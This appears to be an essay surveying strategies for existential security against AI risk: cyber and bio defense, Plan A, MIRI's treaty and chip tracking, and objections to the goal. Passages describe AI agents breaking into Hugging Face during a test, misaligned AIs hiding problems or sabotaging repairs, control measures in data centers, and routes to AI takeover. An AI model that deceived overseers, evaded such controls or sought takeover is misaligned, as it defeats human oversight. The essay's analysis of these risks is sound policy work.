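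Other reports are wrong. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, analyzed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. In October Anthropic began letting maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard listed 629, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

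VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it could trace to Anthropic, and it considers the danger exaggerated. This is good evidence that publishing these flaws has not caused a wave of attacks, but weaker evidence about what would happen if attackers had their own Mythos, because they would look for flaws that nobody has published or patched.

That world may be close. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The most worrying case is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because users can remove its safeguards and its developer can't withdraw it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, estimated in December 2025 that the length of cyber tasks AIs could complete on their own was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, a developer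 whose AI can complete tasks half as long as Mythos can would match Mythos in about eight months. The institute later reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

Glasswing also puts two of Buterin's aims in conflict, because it speeds up defense by letting one company decide who can defend themselves first. Releasing Mythos openly would have been more decentralized, but it would have given attackers the same tool on the same day. Anthropic has since widened access through three levels of vetting, but the problem remains because the same skill is useful for both attack and defense. The Hacker News describes a test on 50 cyber tasks in which the safeguards for ordinary defenders blocked 46 and those for vetted professionals who test systems by attacking them blocked none.

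### A weakness in the mathematics

The next weaknesses found were harder to fix. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and told the US government before the public. They are withholding their methods and say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

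The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so better programming can't remove them. Organizations have to replace the affected methods wherever they use them. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing them on their own systems several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. If two rich and well-informed companies need months, a hospital or a small government will probably need much longer. Replacement also doesn't protect encrypted messages that someone has already copied and stored, if the method used to encrypt them turns out to be weak.

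Defenders were lucky that a replacement already existed. The American standards agency NIST began looking for new methods in 2016 because cryptographers feared that quantum computers would one day break the old ones. It published the first standards in 2024, and the weaknesses the two companies found don't affect them. This is the best recent example of what Bostrom and Buterin recommend, since people spent years building a defense against a machine that did not yet exist, and the defense was ready when a different threat arrived.

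Two separate discoveries within months suggest that other laboratories could make similar ones. The companies acknowledge this when they argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. Because they are not publishing the discoveries' exact dates, outsiders can't tell how long a head start defenders have.

### Biology is harder to patch

The recipe for a vaccine is as easy to copy as a software patch, but defenders still have to manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take them, whereas a virus copies itself. This difference is the main reason to think that attackers may keep the advantage in biology even if defenders eventually win in software.

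Companies that make DNA to order can help prevent attacks by comparing each order with known dangerous sequences and refusing suspicious ones. AI makes this harder because it can design proteins that differ from the known ones and might still be harmful. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested several screening programs against such designs, entirely on computers, and reported in *Science* in October 2025 that the programs had missed many of them. After updates, the programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. So screening can be patched much like software, and here the patch came before any known attack. But it protects only against orders placed with companies that screen, and the roughly 3% of designs still missed matter more when a single failure could start a pandemic.

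AI can also help people notice an outbreak. In January 2025, researchers at the University of Southern California and their partners released METAGENE-1, an AI model trained on genetic material from wastewater to help detect pathogens, including new ones. It did well on tests of distinguishing pathogens from other material. A reliable public warning system also needs regular sampling in many cities and officials who respond to warnings.

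Detecting an outbreak earlier gains less time than one might hope. Suppose infections double every four days and the outbreak is detected when one person in 10,000 has caught the disease. Forty days later, about one in ten has caught it. Detecting the outbreak at one in 100,000 would gain only about 13 more days. Buterin would like vaccines to be widely available within a month of the first cases. That might just be fast enough, but every step would have to go right.

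Slowing the spread gains more time. If infections doubled every eight days, people would have 80 days instead of 40. Slowing it enough would end the outbreak. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters and ventilation cut this to 1.5. If 60% of infected people also stay home and infect nobody, the average drops to 0.6 and the outbreak dies out. Without the filters and ventilation, it would be 1.2 and the outbreak would keep growing. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends roughly this way, with people using pocket air testers to know when to put on a mask.

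Clean air also helps protect people before anyone has identified the disease, so it seems a better investment than faster vaccines alone, although equipping the world's buildings to provide it would take many years. Until then, people's safety depends heavily on very few of those who would want to cause a pandemic having the skills to do it, and AI could supply some of those skills.

### Would the defenses stop a superintelligence?

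Buterin asks how an AI would take over the world and names a defense for each route. Cyber defense should stop it from hacking computers, biological defense from creating a plague, and information defense from persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. Some of these defenses work equally well whoever the attacker is. For example, an air filter removes a virus whether a terrorist or an AI released it.

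Finding flaws first is much less reliable protection against a misaligned superintelligence. The table above assumes that both sides have the same AI, but here the attacker would be better than any AI the defenders could trust. Even if people could patch instantly, an attacker that searches ten times as fast would find a given flaw first in ten cases out of eleven. The defenders' AI might also be the misaligned one, and could then leave flaws in the software it is supposed to repair. Attacks can also begin inside an exercise meant to make AI safer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their cyber skills.

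Defenders do better when they don't have to outthink the attacker. Formal verification allows this by proving mathematically that a program does exactly what its specification requires. An AI can write the proof and a small, simple program can check it, so people don't have to trust the AI. Even a superintelligence can't exploit a bug that the proof has ruled out. But a proof covers only what the specification describes, so an attacking AI could still exploit faulty hardware or persuade an employee to hand over a password.

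Most cryptography has no such proof of security. Instead, as Anthropic and OpenAI put it, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". The weaknesses they announced had always existed, but those attempts missed them until more capable AIs came along. A system's good record against human attackers is therefore a poor guide to how it would hold up against a superintelligence.

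Persuasion is even harder to defend against, and a superintelligence might not need to attack if people gave it power because it was useful. Buterin accepts that people with ordinary tools could not match an AI that thinks a thousand times faster. He proposes keeping AI as a tool for now, connecting it more and more closely to human brains, and eventually creating a superintelligence that is part human. This proposal is much more speculative than air filters and secure software, but his hope of keeping people in control depends on it.

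The whole program also takes time. The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, which is too soon to rebuild the world's software and ventilation. He responded with two measures to gain time. The first is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over to cause a catastrophe, so that they have a reason to secure it. The second, if liability were not enough, is the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. He calls both measures temporary because a laptop can probably do in five years what a supercomputer can do today, so the defenses would have to be ready by then.

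## Slowing AI down first

Buterin would cut the world's computing power only as a last resort, to give defenders a year or two to catch up. Other writers want to slow AI down first. Some think AI labor can make the world secure only if people have years to use it. Others think nobody should rely on it for this purpose until people understand AI far better.

### How much time each plan buys

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) ranks five plans by how much political will they require. More political will means more time for safety work before AI becomes powerful enough to take over.

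| Plan | Who holds AI back | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Nobody, but a small team inside the company works on safety with limited computing power | Almost none |
| E | Nobody, and hardly anyone works on safety | None |

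Under Plan C, the company uses its lead over its rivals to work on safety, then hands the remaining work to AIs that it has had only months to check. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

He still wants people to work mainly on Plans C and D, because he weighs how likely each plan is as well as how dangerous it is. Suppose, with invented odds, that the world has a 5% chance of following Plan A, where the risk of takeover is 7%, and a 40% chance of following a plan where the risk is 40%. Research that cuts the risk under Plan A by a fifth would lower the total risk by 0.07 percentage points, while the same proportional cut under the likelier plan would lower it by 3.2 points.

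Each percentage point of probability that a campaign for Plan A shifts from the riskier plan to Plan A lowers the total risk by a third of a point. A campaign that shifted ten points would do about as much good as the research on the likelier plan. Whether to work inside companies or try to influence governments therefore depends largely on how much political change is achievable.

### Plan A, year by year

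Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040*, a scenario that works out the top rung of this ladder in detail. Its proposal is also called Plan A. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the project were already known for *AI 2027*, a forecast that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, ten years after it would otherwise have arrived.

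Scott Alexander wrote parts of the scenario without being one of its named authors. His summary, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), describes roughly these steps:

1. In the late 2020s, an American president who fears losing control of AI proposes joint regulation to China. China accepts because it has similar fears and is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.
2. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. They move nearly all of them into licensed data centers, where each side can audit the other.
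3. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable AIs under a shared ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate.
4. In the mid-2030s, the two countries stop raising the ceiling, at about the level of the best human experts.
5. Huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment, and others help voters and politicians reason about what to do.
6. Around 2040, if people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments give them final control over weapons such as nuclear missiles. People still make ordinary policy, but an AI could refuse to launch the missiles for someone attempting a coup.

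Alexander mentions about ten years of work after the pause, but a pause in the mid-2030s and a handover in 2040 leave only about five. The plan doesn't depend on the 2040 date, because the pause can continue if alignment is still unsolved then. Even after the handover, Alexander would let the AIs take until 2100 to make superintelligence safe.

According to the scenario, this work needs years because the usual way of fixing technology, waiting for it to fail and then repairing it, may not work. Kokotajlo explained in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a misaligned AI might understand its situation and hide the problem until it no longer needed to. He also expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to restart some training runs with a different design. A few months are therefore not enough, and he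 thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be if people did the research without AI.

The AIs that do the research in step 5 might themselves be misaligned. Plan A deals with this mainly through control, which means keeping AIs where they can do little harm even if they are misaligned. The data centers' connections to the outside are so slow that copying an AI's weights (the numbers that make up the model) would take decades, and guards search everyone for storage devices on the way out. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the researchers' AIs do and alert human monitors to anything suspicious. People also test the defenses with AIs told to act as if they were misaligned. Once this controlled research has produced AIs honest enough to trust with research, Plan A uses them in far larger numbers to look for a kind of AI that people can prove safe.

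This arrangement is much stricter than anything AI companies use now. Kokotajlo cites the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as evidence that nobody can really control AIs even today. The attack is weak evidence about how well a purpose-built facility would work, but it shows that Plan A needs better containment than today's, for far more capable AIs.

Kokotajlo also wants the deal to make AI research public. Companies would publish how they train their models and what goes on in their research data centers, while customers' conversations would stay private. Outsiders could then spot dangerous methods or hidden biases, and other countries could catch up, which would keep one company or government from gaining overwhelming power.

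Even with the slowdown, economic output in the scenario roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs. Everyone else lives on a dividend that the government pays out of the growth.

According to 80,000 Hours, the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it happens. That is higher than Greenblatt's 7%, which covers only AI takeover, and Ord's estimate of one in ten for existential catastrophe from AI over the whole century. Kokotajlo compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone and defends it only as the least bad one he knows. He thinks a takeover is more likely than not under present conditions.

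### The risks of going too slowly

Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for finishing within a decade or two rather than following an even slower plan, despite the 15% still at stake.

The most important problem with slowing AI down first is that treaties break down. The START agreements limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI agreement had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 74% chance of lasting ten years but only a 22% chance of lasting fifty. A country that waited fifty years without making progress on alignment would probably end up back in the AI race.

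Hidden projects also get more dangerous with time. The AI Futures Project estimates that the Chinese and US governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If either country secretly trained AI on the remaining 1.5%, the group calculates that it would take that country more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. But chips and algorithms keep improving, so a dangerous AI might eventually need only the computers of a university department, and no inspection system could find every set of computers that small.

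Alexander also considers the risks that safe AI could help remove, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. This is the same trade-off Carlsmith describes, and both think it justifies a delay of decades at most.

These reasons depend on each other. People need to hurry because the deal may collapse, but a collapse would be so dangerous partly because, under Plan A, people keep building chips and better AIs while the deal lasts. If the deal left the world with fewer chips, its collapse would be less dangerous.

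### MIRI's off switch

MIRI wants a deal of that kind. Its 2017 plan relied on a limited AGI to end the acute risk period, but from mid-2023 MIRI increasingly tried to persuade governments and the public to stop before anyone builds AGI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out the position of MIRI's governance team, which wants governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Governments would then use it for a "Halt", a global ban on developing and deploying the most advanced AIs until people have good reason to think they can proceed without a catastrophe, which could take decades.

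Separating the switch from the halt makes political sense, because a government that doubts AI will ever escape control may still want to be able to stop it in an emergency or keep it from terrorists. Barnett and Scher compare the halt with three alternatives: a US government race to superintelligence, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries sabotage each other's AI projects. They rate the risk of losing control as low only under the halt, but they rate the halt's risk of a bad lock-in as medium and list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks. In Ord's terms, a halt preserves humanity's potential for as long as it lasts, but people still have to make use of that time.

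*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns the halt into a draft treaty. A council would govern it, starting with the United States and China, and other countries would join over time. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The limit is lower than the amount of computing used for two freely downloadable models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing AIs.

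To enforce this, governments would have to find the chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025. Running nonstop, they would need roughly two to five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only one to three weeks to reach 10²². It would therefore be hard to break the ban in secret, but much easier to run smaller jobs without the required approval.

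The treaty also restricts research, a step that Scher and colleagues call controversial and normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI to a third each year. At that rate, an AI that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, few enough that anyone could train it without approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of progress.

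Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence to check that nobody does the forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Checking research is still the weakest part of the treaty. It is harder than counting chips because a good idea may fit on one page and the person who has it may tell nobody.

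The halt has no fixed end. Lifting it might require that alignment researchers have been solving such problems for years and that there is broad agreement their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also want answers to unemployment and concentrated power first.

### Who should do the alignment research

MIRI and the AI Futures Project both want a verified deal between the United States and China. They disagree most about whether AIs should do the research that the deal would make time for.

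Scher and colleagues think that AI strong enough to solve alignment is already too dangerous to rely on. The first AIs to match human abilities may be unable to solve the problem quickly. More capable ones would have a better chance, but building them adds to the danger they are supposed to remove. In either case, people would need AIs that sincerely try to help, or a way to get good work out of AIs that don't. Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely and think it would be hard to justify confidence in either. They concede that relying on AI to solve alignment might work if developers were much more cautious than they are today, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

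They also object to stopping late. Until someone trains an AI that can cause a catastrophe when it runs, inspectors only have to prevent certain kinds of training. After that, they also have to control what every copy does. Plan A pauses AI development at the level of the best human experts, so it requires this control, and most of its security measures are there to provide it.

Kokotajlo answers that people can't finish the job alone in the time they are likely to get. He finds it plausible that a billion human-level AIs, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could solve alignment in a few years. But this estimate depends on the AIs being aligned and not deceiving anyone, which MIRI doubts. Plan A proposes starting with AIs that people don't trust, keeping them under control, and using their work to build ones that deserve more trust. This avoids the circularity of needing aligned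 AIs to solve alignment, but only if people can tell good alignment research from bad while the AIs doing it may be trying to fool them.

MIRI's supporters have to explain what people would do with decades of delay. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter proposed enhancing human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide whether and how to build superintelligence. One of the scenario's authors replied that raising the whole population's intelligence enough was almost impossible within 30 years, and that more intelligent people might just race faster. Many researchers at the leading AI companies are already very intelligent. The commenter expected most enhanced people to want to stop any who did race. Neither had much evidence, because nobody has ever enhanced human intelligence in this way.

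Another commenter thought the world might improve by itself during a long halt, as Europe has since 1926. If the great powers of 2126 got along as well as France and Germany do now, restarting AI would be much safer. But Europe went through the Second World War in that time, so a long halt might also include a major war.

The same commenter suggested destroying the factories that make advanced chips, along with the machines that supply them. If the deal then collapsed, rebuilding everything and retraining advanced AIs would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive the deal. The author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried mainly about a hidden project with 100,000 chips. In Plan A, such a project would be far behind everyone else's AIs, but in a world without advanced computing it might dominate. The commenter replied that a hidden AI would still need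 robots and factories to take over the world, and that other countries would notice and bomb them.

Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that getting rid of the chips would mean a country that broke the treaty might take a decade or more to build what it needed. They decided against it because they wanted to keep today's AIs in use and make the treaty easier to accept. On this point, MIRI's draft is closer to Plan A than to what some of Plan A's critics demand.

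### Can governments find the chips?

Neither deal works unless each side can be sure that the other isn't hiding a large project. New chips are the easiest to track, because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. Most existing chips sit in data centers that are too big and use too much electricity to hide. Governments would trace the rest through sales records.

Inspectors then have to check what the chips are doing. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but Astral Codex Ten estimates that it could be ready in one to two years. According to 80,000 Hours, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would work on site at first, because remote methods are at an early stage and an owner might get around them if nobody knows where the chips are.

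The best test of tracing so far is discouraging. The research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. Its 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so even careful outsiders can't narrow the number to within a factor of five. The hidden project in *AI 2040* has about 500,000, so smugglers have probably already moved enough chips for a project like it.

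This doesn't refute the 98.5% estimate. The scenario expects about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, and 660,000 is a third of 1% of that. China also has no reason today to help the United States count chips. Under a deal, it would open its data centers to auditors, who could compare the chips inside with sales records and electricity use. But as Scher and colleagues point out, the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their percentage. If the hidden share stayed at 1.5% while the total grew a hundredfold, the number of hidden chips would too.

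Some readers objected that tracing chips would require a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies with a story about a Washington insider who found that people in Silicon Valley called even ordinary regulation world dictatorship. That reply is reasonable for chips, which are expensive industrial equipment that few people will ever own in quantity. It is less convincing for MIRI's restrictions on research, which involve watching particular people because of what they know. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the treaty, but argue that without it, one to ten people might control a superintelligence.

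### What happens if the deal fails

Plan A lets the number of chips grow during the slowdown. It favors AI progress from more computing power over progress from new algorithms, because a hidden project can copy an algorithm but not a data center. With more computing power, developers can also use larger models that reason in readable language, which are easier to check.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, compares this to building with dry wood when there is a fire outside the city. By the scenario's estimates, total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes AI-driven AI research about five times as fast. A burst of progress that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

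This matters less the more dangerous the race would have been anyway. Davidson points out that someone who already expects a 99% chance of extinction has little to lose from a faster race, while someone who expects 10% could lose a great deal. So people who still need persuading that a slowdown is worthwhile have more reason to worry about this flaw in Plan A than those who most want one.

The scenario's proposed solution to this problem is to let each side destroy the other's chips. The United States would put its new data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. American chips would stop working without regular coded permission from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. If one side cheated, the other would destroy its new data centers, and both would be roughly back where they started.

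Davidson doubts that either country would go through with destroying the other's data centers over cheating. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed the American data centers, the United States would destroy China's in return. Both would also have to destroy the new chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy, because otherwise the cheater could quickly rebuild. China wouldn't even gain an advantage, since chips in storage from before the deal would survive on both sides, and the United States would have about ten times as many. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to strike first, but here each side has to believe that the other *would* strike, despite the enormous damage it would suffer in return.

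Davidson's alternative is to freeze the number of chips and let AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, whereas destroying chips that people have come to depend on would be very hard. This is a strong argument for freezing chip numbers first. The drawback is that, by MIRI's figures, better software cuts the computing needed to a third each year, which would soon bring dangerous AI within reach of ordinary computers. Fewer chips would probably slow algorithmic progress as well, since researchers need them for experiments, though nobody knows by how much. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer and remains sympathetic to Plan A.

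### Where coordination stands

Even with perfect verification, the United States and China would still have to agree on who ends up ahead. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A makes the deal attractive to China by giving Chinese companies time and algorithms to catch up, and that Washington would reject it for that reason. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. Davidson shares part of Friedman's worry, because if the deal failed and the data centers weren't destroyed, China would be in a much stronger position than it is now.

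The objection assumes that the lead is worth having. MIRI denies this, arguing that a misaligned superintelligence would be as deadly to the country that built it as to everyone else. A government that believed this would have little reason to insist on staying ahead. But in November 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

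Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should slow its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues are less hopeful about the United States acting alone. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two countries would gain perhaps a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. Six months would still be useful if negotiators were already close to an agreement.

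After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

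US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported the most specific commitment, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this commitment, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

MIRI's staged version of its treaty begins with transparency and confidence-building measures, so a dialogue and an incident channel would be a natural start. But neither country has announced anything that limits training or lets inspectors count chips. The agreement Bessent described would also rule out parts of the slowdown plans if the two countries took it literally. One is Davidson's suggestion to let reliable AIs bomb a cheater's data centers without human approval, because people might hesitate for too long. Another is the end of Plan A, which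 gives AIs the final say over nuclear weapons.

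## Objections to existential security as the goal

Most ways of keeping existential risk low, including slowing AI down for years, would require large sacrifices. Some writers doubt that existential security is worth these sacrifices, and others doubt that it is achievable. Some of these objections apply to the goal itself, and others only to particular routes to it.

### More than survival

Bostrom proposed "Maxipok", a rule of thumb that altruists should maximize the chance of an OK outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, 2026) argues that this rule can do harm. In its main example, terrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century with an advanced bioweapon. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also make the world permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, and the future 5% less valuable.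 Under Maxipok, altruists should still choose the world government, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

The effect of any action has two parts. Write P for the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K for the average value of the future if humanity avoids one, and P′ and K′ for the same quantities after the action. The action then changes the expected value of the future by

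(P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K).

The first term is the gain from safety, and the second is the change in how good a safe future would be. If K is 100, the world government adds 1 point through safety but subtracts 5 through quality. This result depends on the risk being small, because a world government that removed a risk of more than 5% would be worth having. Ord estimates the total existential risk this century at one in six.

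Maxipok would still be a good rule if nearly every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly the best possible, and nobody could steer toward anything in between. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers several reasons to believe this. One is that any decent civilization might gradually become a near-perfect one. But an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid learning it. Very rich people might run out of selfish uses for their wealth and spend the rest on moral aims, but those aims could be mistaken, such as building endless temples to a favorite god.

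Another reason is that value might have a ceiling, while suffering doesn't seem to have a matching limit. A hundred billion happy people living in peace and freedom may already seem about as good as a future can get. But humanity could in principle reach about 10²² star systems. A future that filled them all with misery would be so bad that even a minuscule chance of it could make extinction look preferable, which is contrary to maxipok.

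The best use of resources might also be so much better than any other that only futures devoted to it matter. The paper leaves this open, but points out that different groups could divide space between them. If some put their share to the best use and others waste theirs, the total value could fall anywhere between nothing and the best possible. This is the paper's most convincing point because it holds even if every group ends up at one extreme or the other.

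A defender of Maxipok could say that only extinction has permanent effects. But then an AI takeover wouldn't matter much, because the AIs would carry on a civilization that people started. Anyone who counts a takeover as an existential catastrophe already accepts that changes other than extinction can be permanent. According to the paper, a permanent lock-in of values or institutions this century is at least as likely as extinction.

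This objection affects how to divide AI labor between making catastrophe less likely and improving the future that follows if humanity avoids it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe and would then get a future worth 30% of the best one. Another percentage point of safety adds 0.3 points of expected value, while another point of quality adds 0.8. Safety would be the better use of AI labor only if a point of it took less than three eighths as much labor as a point of quality. Nobody knows how much labor either would take. To improve quality, *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests work such as AI-assisted moral reflection, rules for the treatment of digital beings, and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. An AI's ethical arguments are much harder to check than its forecasts or code, which is a reason to be careful about how much of this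 work to hand over.

Ord's answer is to put safety first and leave the question of what a good future would be to the long reflection. This works if people make no irreversible decisions in the meantime. A weaker version of the either-or picture may also be right. A regime that permanently imposed a mistaken idea of the good could easily lose nearly all of the future's value, and preventing such a regime would then already count as reducing existential risk.

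Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that Ord's sequence is circular. He wants people to become secure before they decide what humanity's potential is, but they can't tell what threatens that potential until they have decided. Someone who hopes that humans will overcome their biological limits may see a long halt to AI as a threat, while others see the technology itself as one. Cremer and Kemp accept that nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction and that almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter. That is enough agreement to start on, but it gives people no way to settle harder cases, such as whether a century-long halt would be safety or stagnation.

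The objection therefore rules out security as the only goal, but security could still be the right first goal, unless reaching it means making permanent choices before anyone has had time to think about them.

### The price in freedom

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and he thinks humanity has avoided one only by luck. For example, a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both hard to make. If a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass had been enough, an inventive science student could have worked out how to destroy a city.

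Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that at least a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

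Milder remedies aren't enough if he is right. Halving the number of people who want to destroy civilization might cut the risk from such easy weapons by only 5 or 10%, because very few users could be enough to cause the destruction. Developing defenses first gives people more time but can't solve the problem if attackers keep the advantage permanently. The general solution is therefore extremely effective policing within countries, together with a global authority that can settle the most dangerous disputes between them.

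As an illustration, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, and AI watches the recordings for suspicious activity. An officer who sees something alarming can question the wearer or send a drone. If the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of its economic output. Governments would have to build the system in advance, because they might get only hours or days of warning. Even on standby, it would risk what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government would only have to switch it on. He suggests a design that works only if several independent parties agree.

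In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom doesn't say that the world should build a system of extensive preventive policing, all things considered. He recommends starting with partial measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories. He also sets a low bar for "devastation", which the death of 15% of the world's people would meet. Humanity could recover from that, so existential security might require much less policing than the paper's main hypothesis implies.

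Hobson and Corry nevertheless treat the paper as a warning of where such reasoning leads. In *Existential security*, they draw on a school of security studies that sees calling something an existential threat as a political act, because the label justifies measures that ordinary politics would not allow. "Humanity" can't speak for itself, so somebody has to decide what protecting it requires. They fear that the decision will fall to "a global security elite" that acts within the existing international hierarchy and presents its own interests as everyone's.

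Some critics distinguish threats from risks. A threat is usually specific and imminent, and it can pass. A risk can be any condition that might make future harm possible, and there are always more such conditions. Governments that treat risks as threats may therefore keep adding exceptional measures and never have a reason to end them.

Hobson and Corry criticize the framework that Nathan Sears proposed in 2020, not Ord's idea of a state of low risk, but their point about risk applies to Ord's idea at least as well. By Ord's arithmetic, risk has to stay extremely low or keep falling for as long as humanity lasts, so no government could ever declare the emergency over. Ord partly answers this by counting an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe. A permanent police state would therefore be a failure to reach existential security, however few people died. But this excludes only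 the worst cases, and still allows a police state that lasts three centuries and then collapses, or a mildly authoritarian world government that makes the future 5% less valuable.

A better answer from the AI-strategy literature is that the routes differ greatly in how much control they need. Buterin's air filters and secure software protect people without watching them. Plan A involves inspections, but mainly of data centers, and AI chips are far easier to track than glass and batteries. This advantage would disappear if dangerous AI could run on a laptop. Inspectors would then have to watch people instead, unless defenses had become good enough.

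The objection counts most against routes that let dangerous technology become cheap before defenses are ready, and against routes that are vague about enforcement. Yudkowsky also criticized Critch's emitters for being vague about enforcement. The objection would count against the goal itself if some cheap technology could cause an existential catastrophe and no defense worked against it. People would then have to choose between intense surveillance and a high risk of that catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that some people find Bostrom's solution appealing and others find it appalling, and they want democratic deliberation to decide which risks are acceptable. That is reasonable, though a vote in one country wouldn't protect it from a weapon built in another.

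### Who can change course afterward

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas (2024) begin *The Choice Transition* with a long view of history, in which physics gave rise to biological evolution, and evolution to human culture, without any foresight. People can plan on a small or medium scale, as with a vaccination campaign, but forces such as arms races and markets still shape much of the larger course of events. For example, nuclear weapons, social media and climate change are not what people in the 1870s hoped for their great-great-grandchildren.

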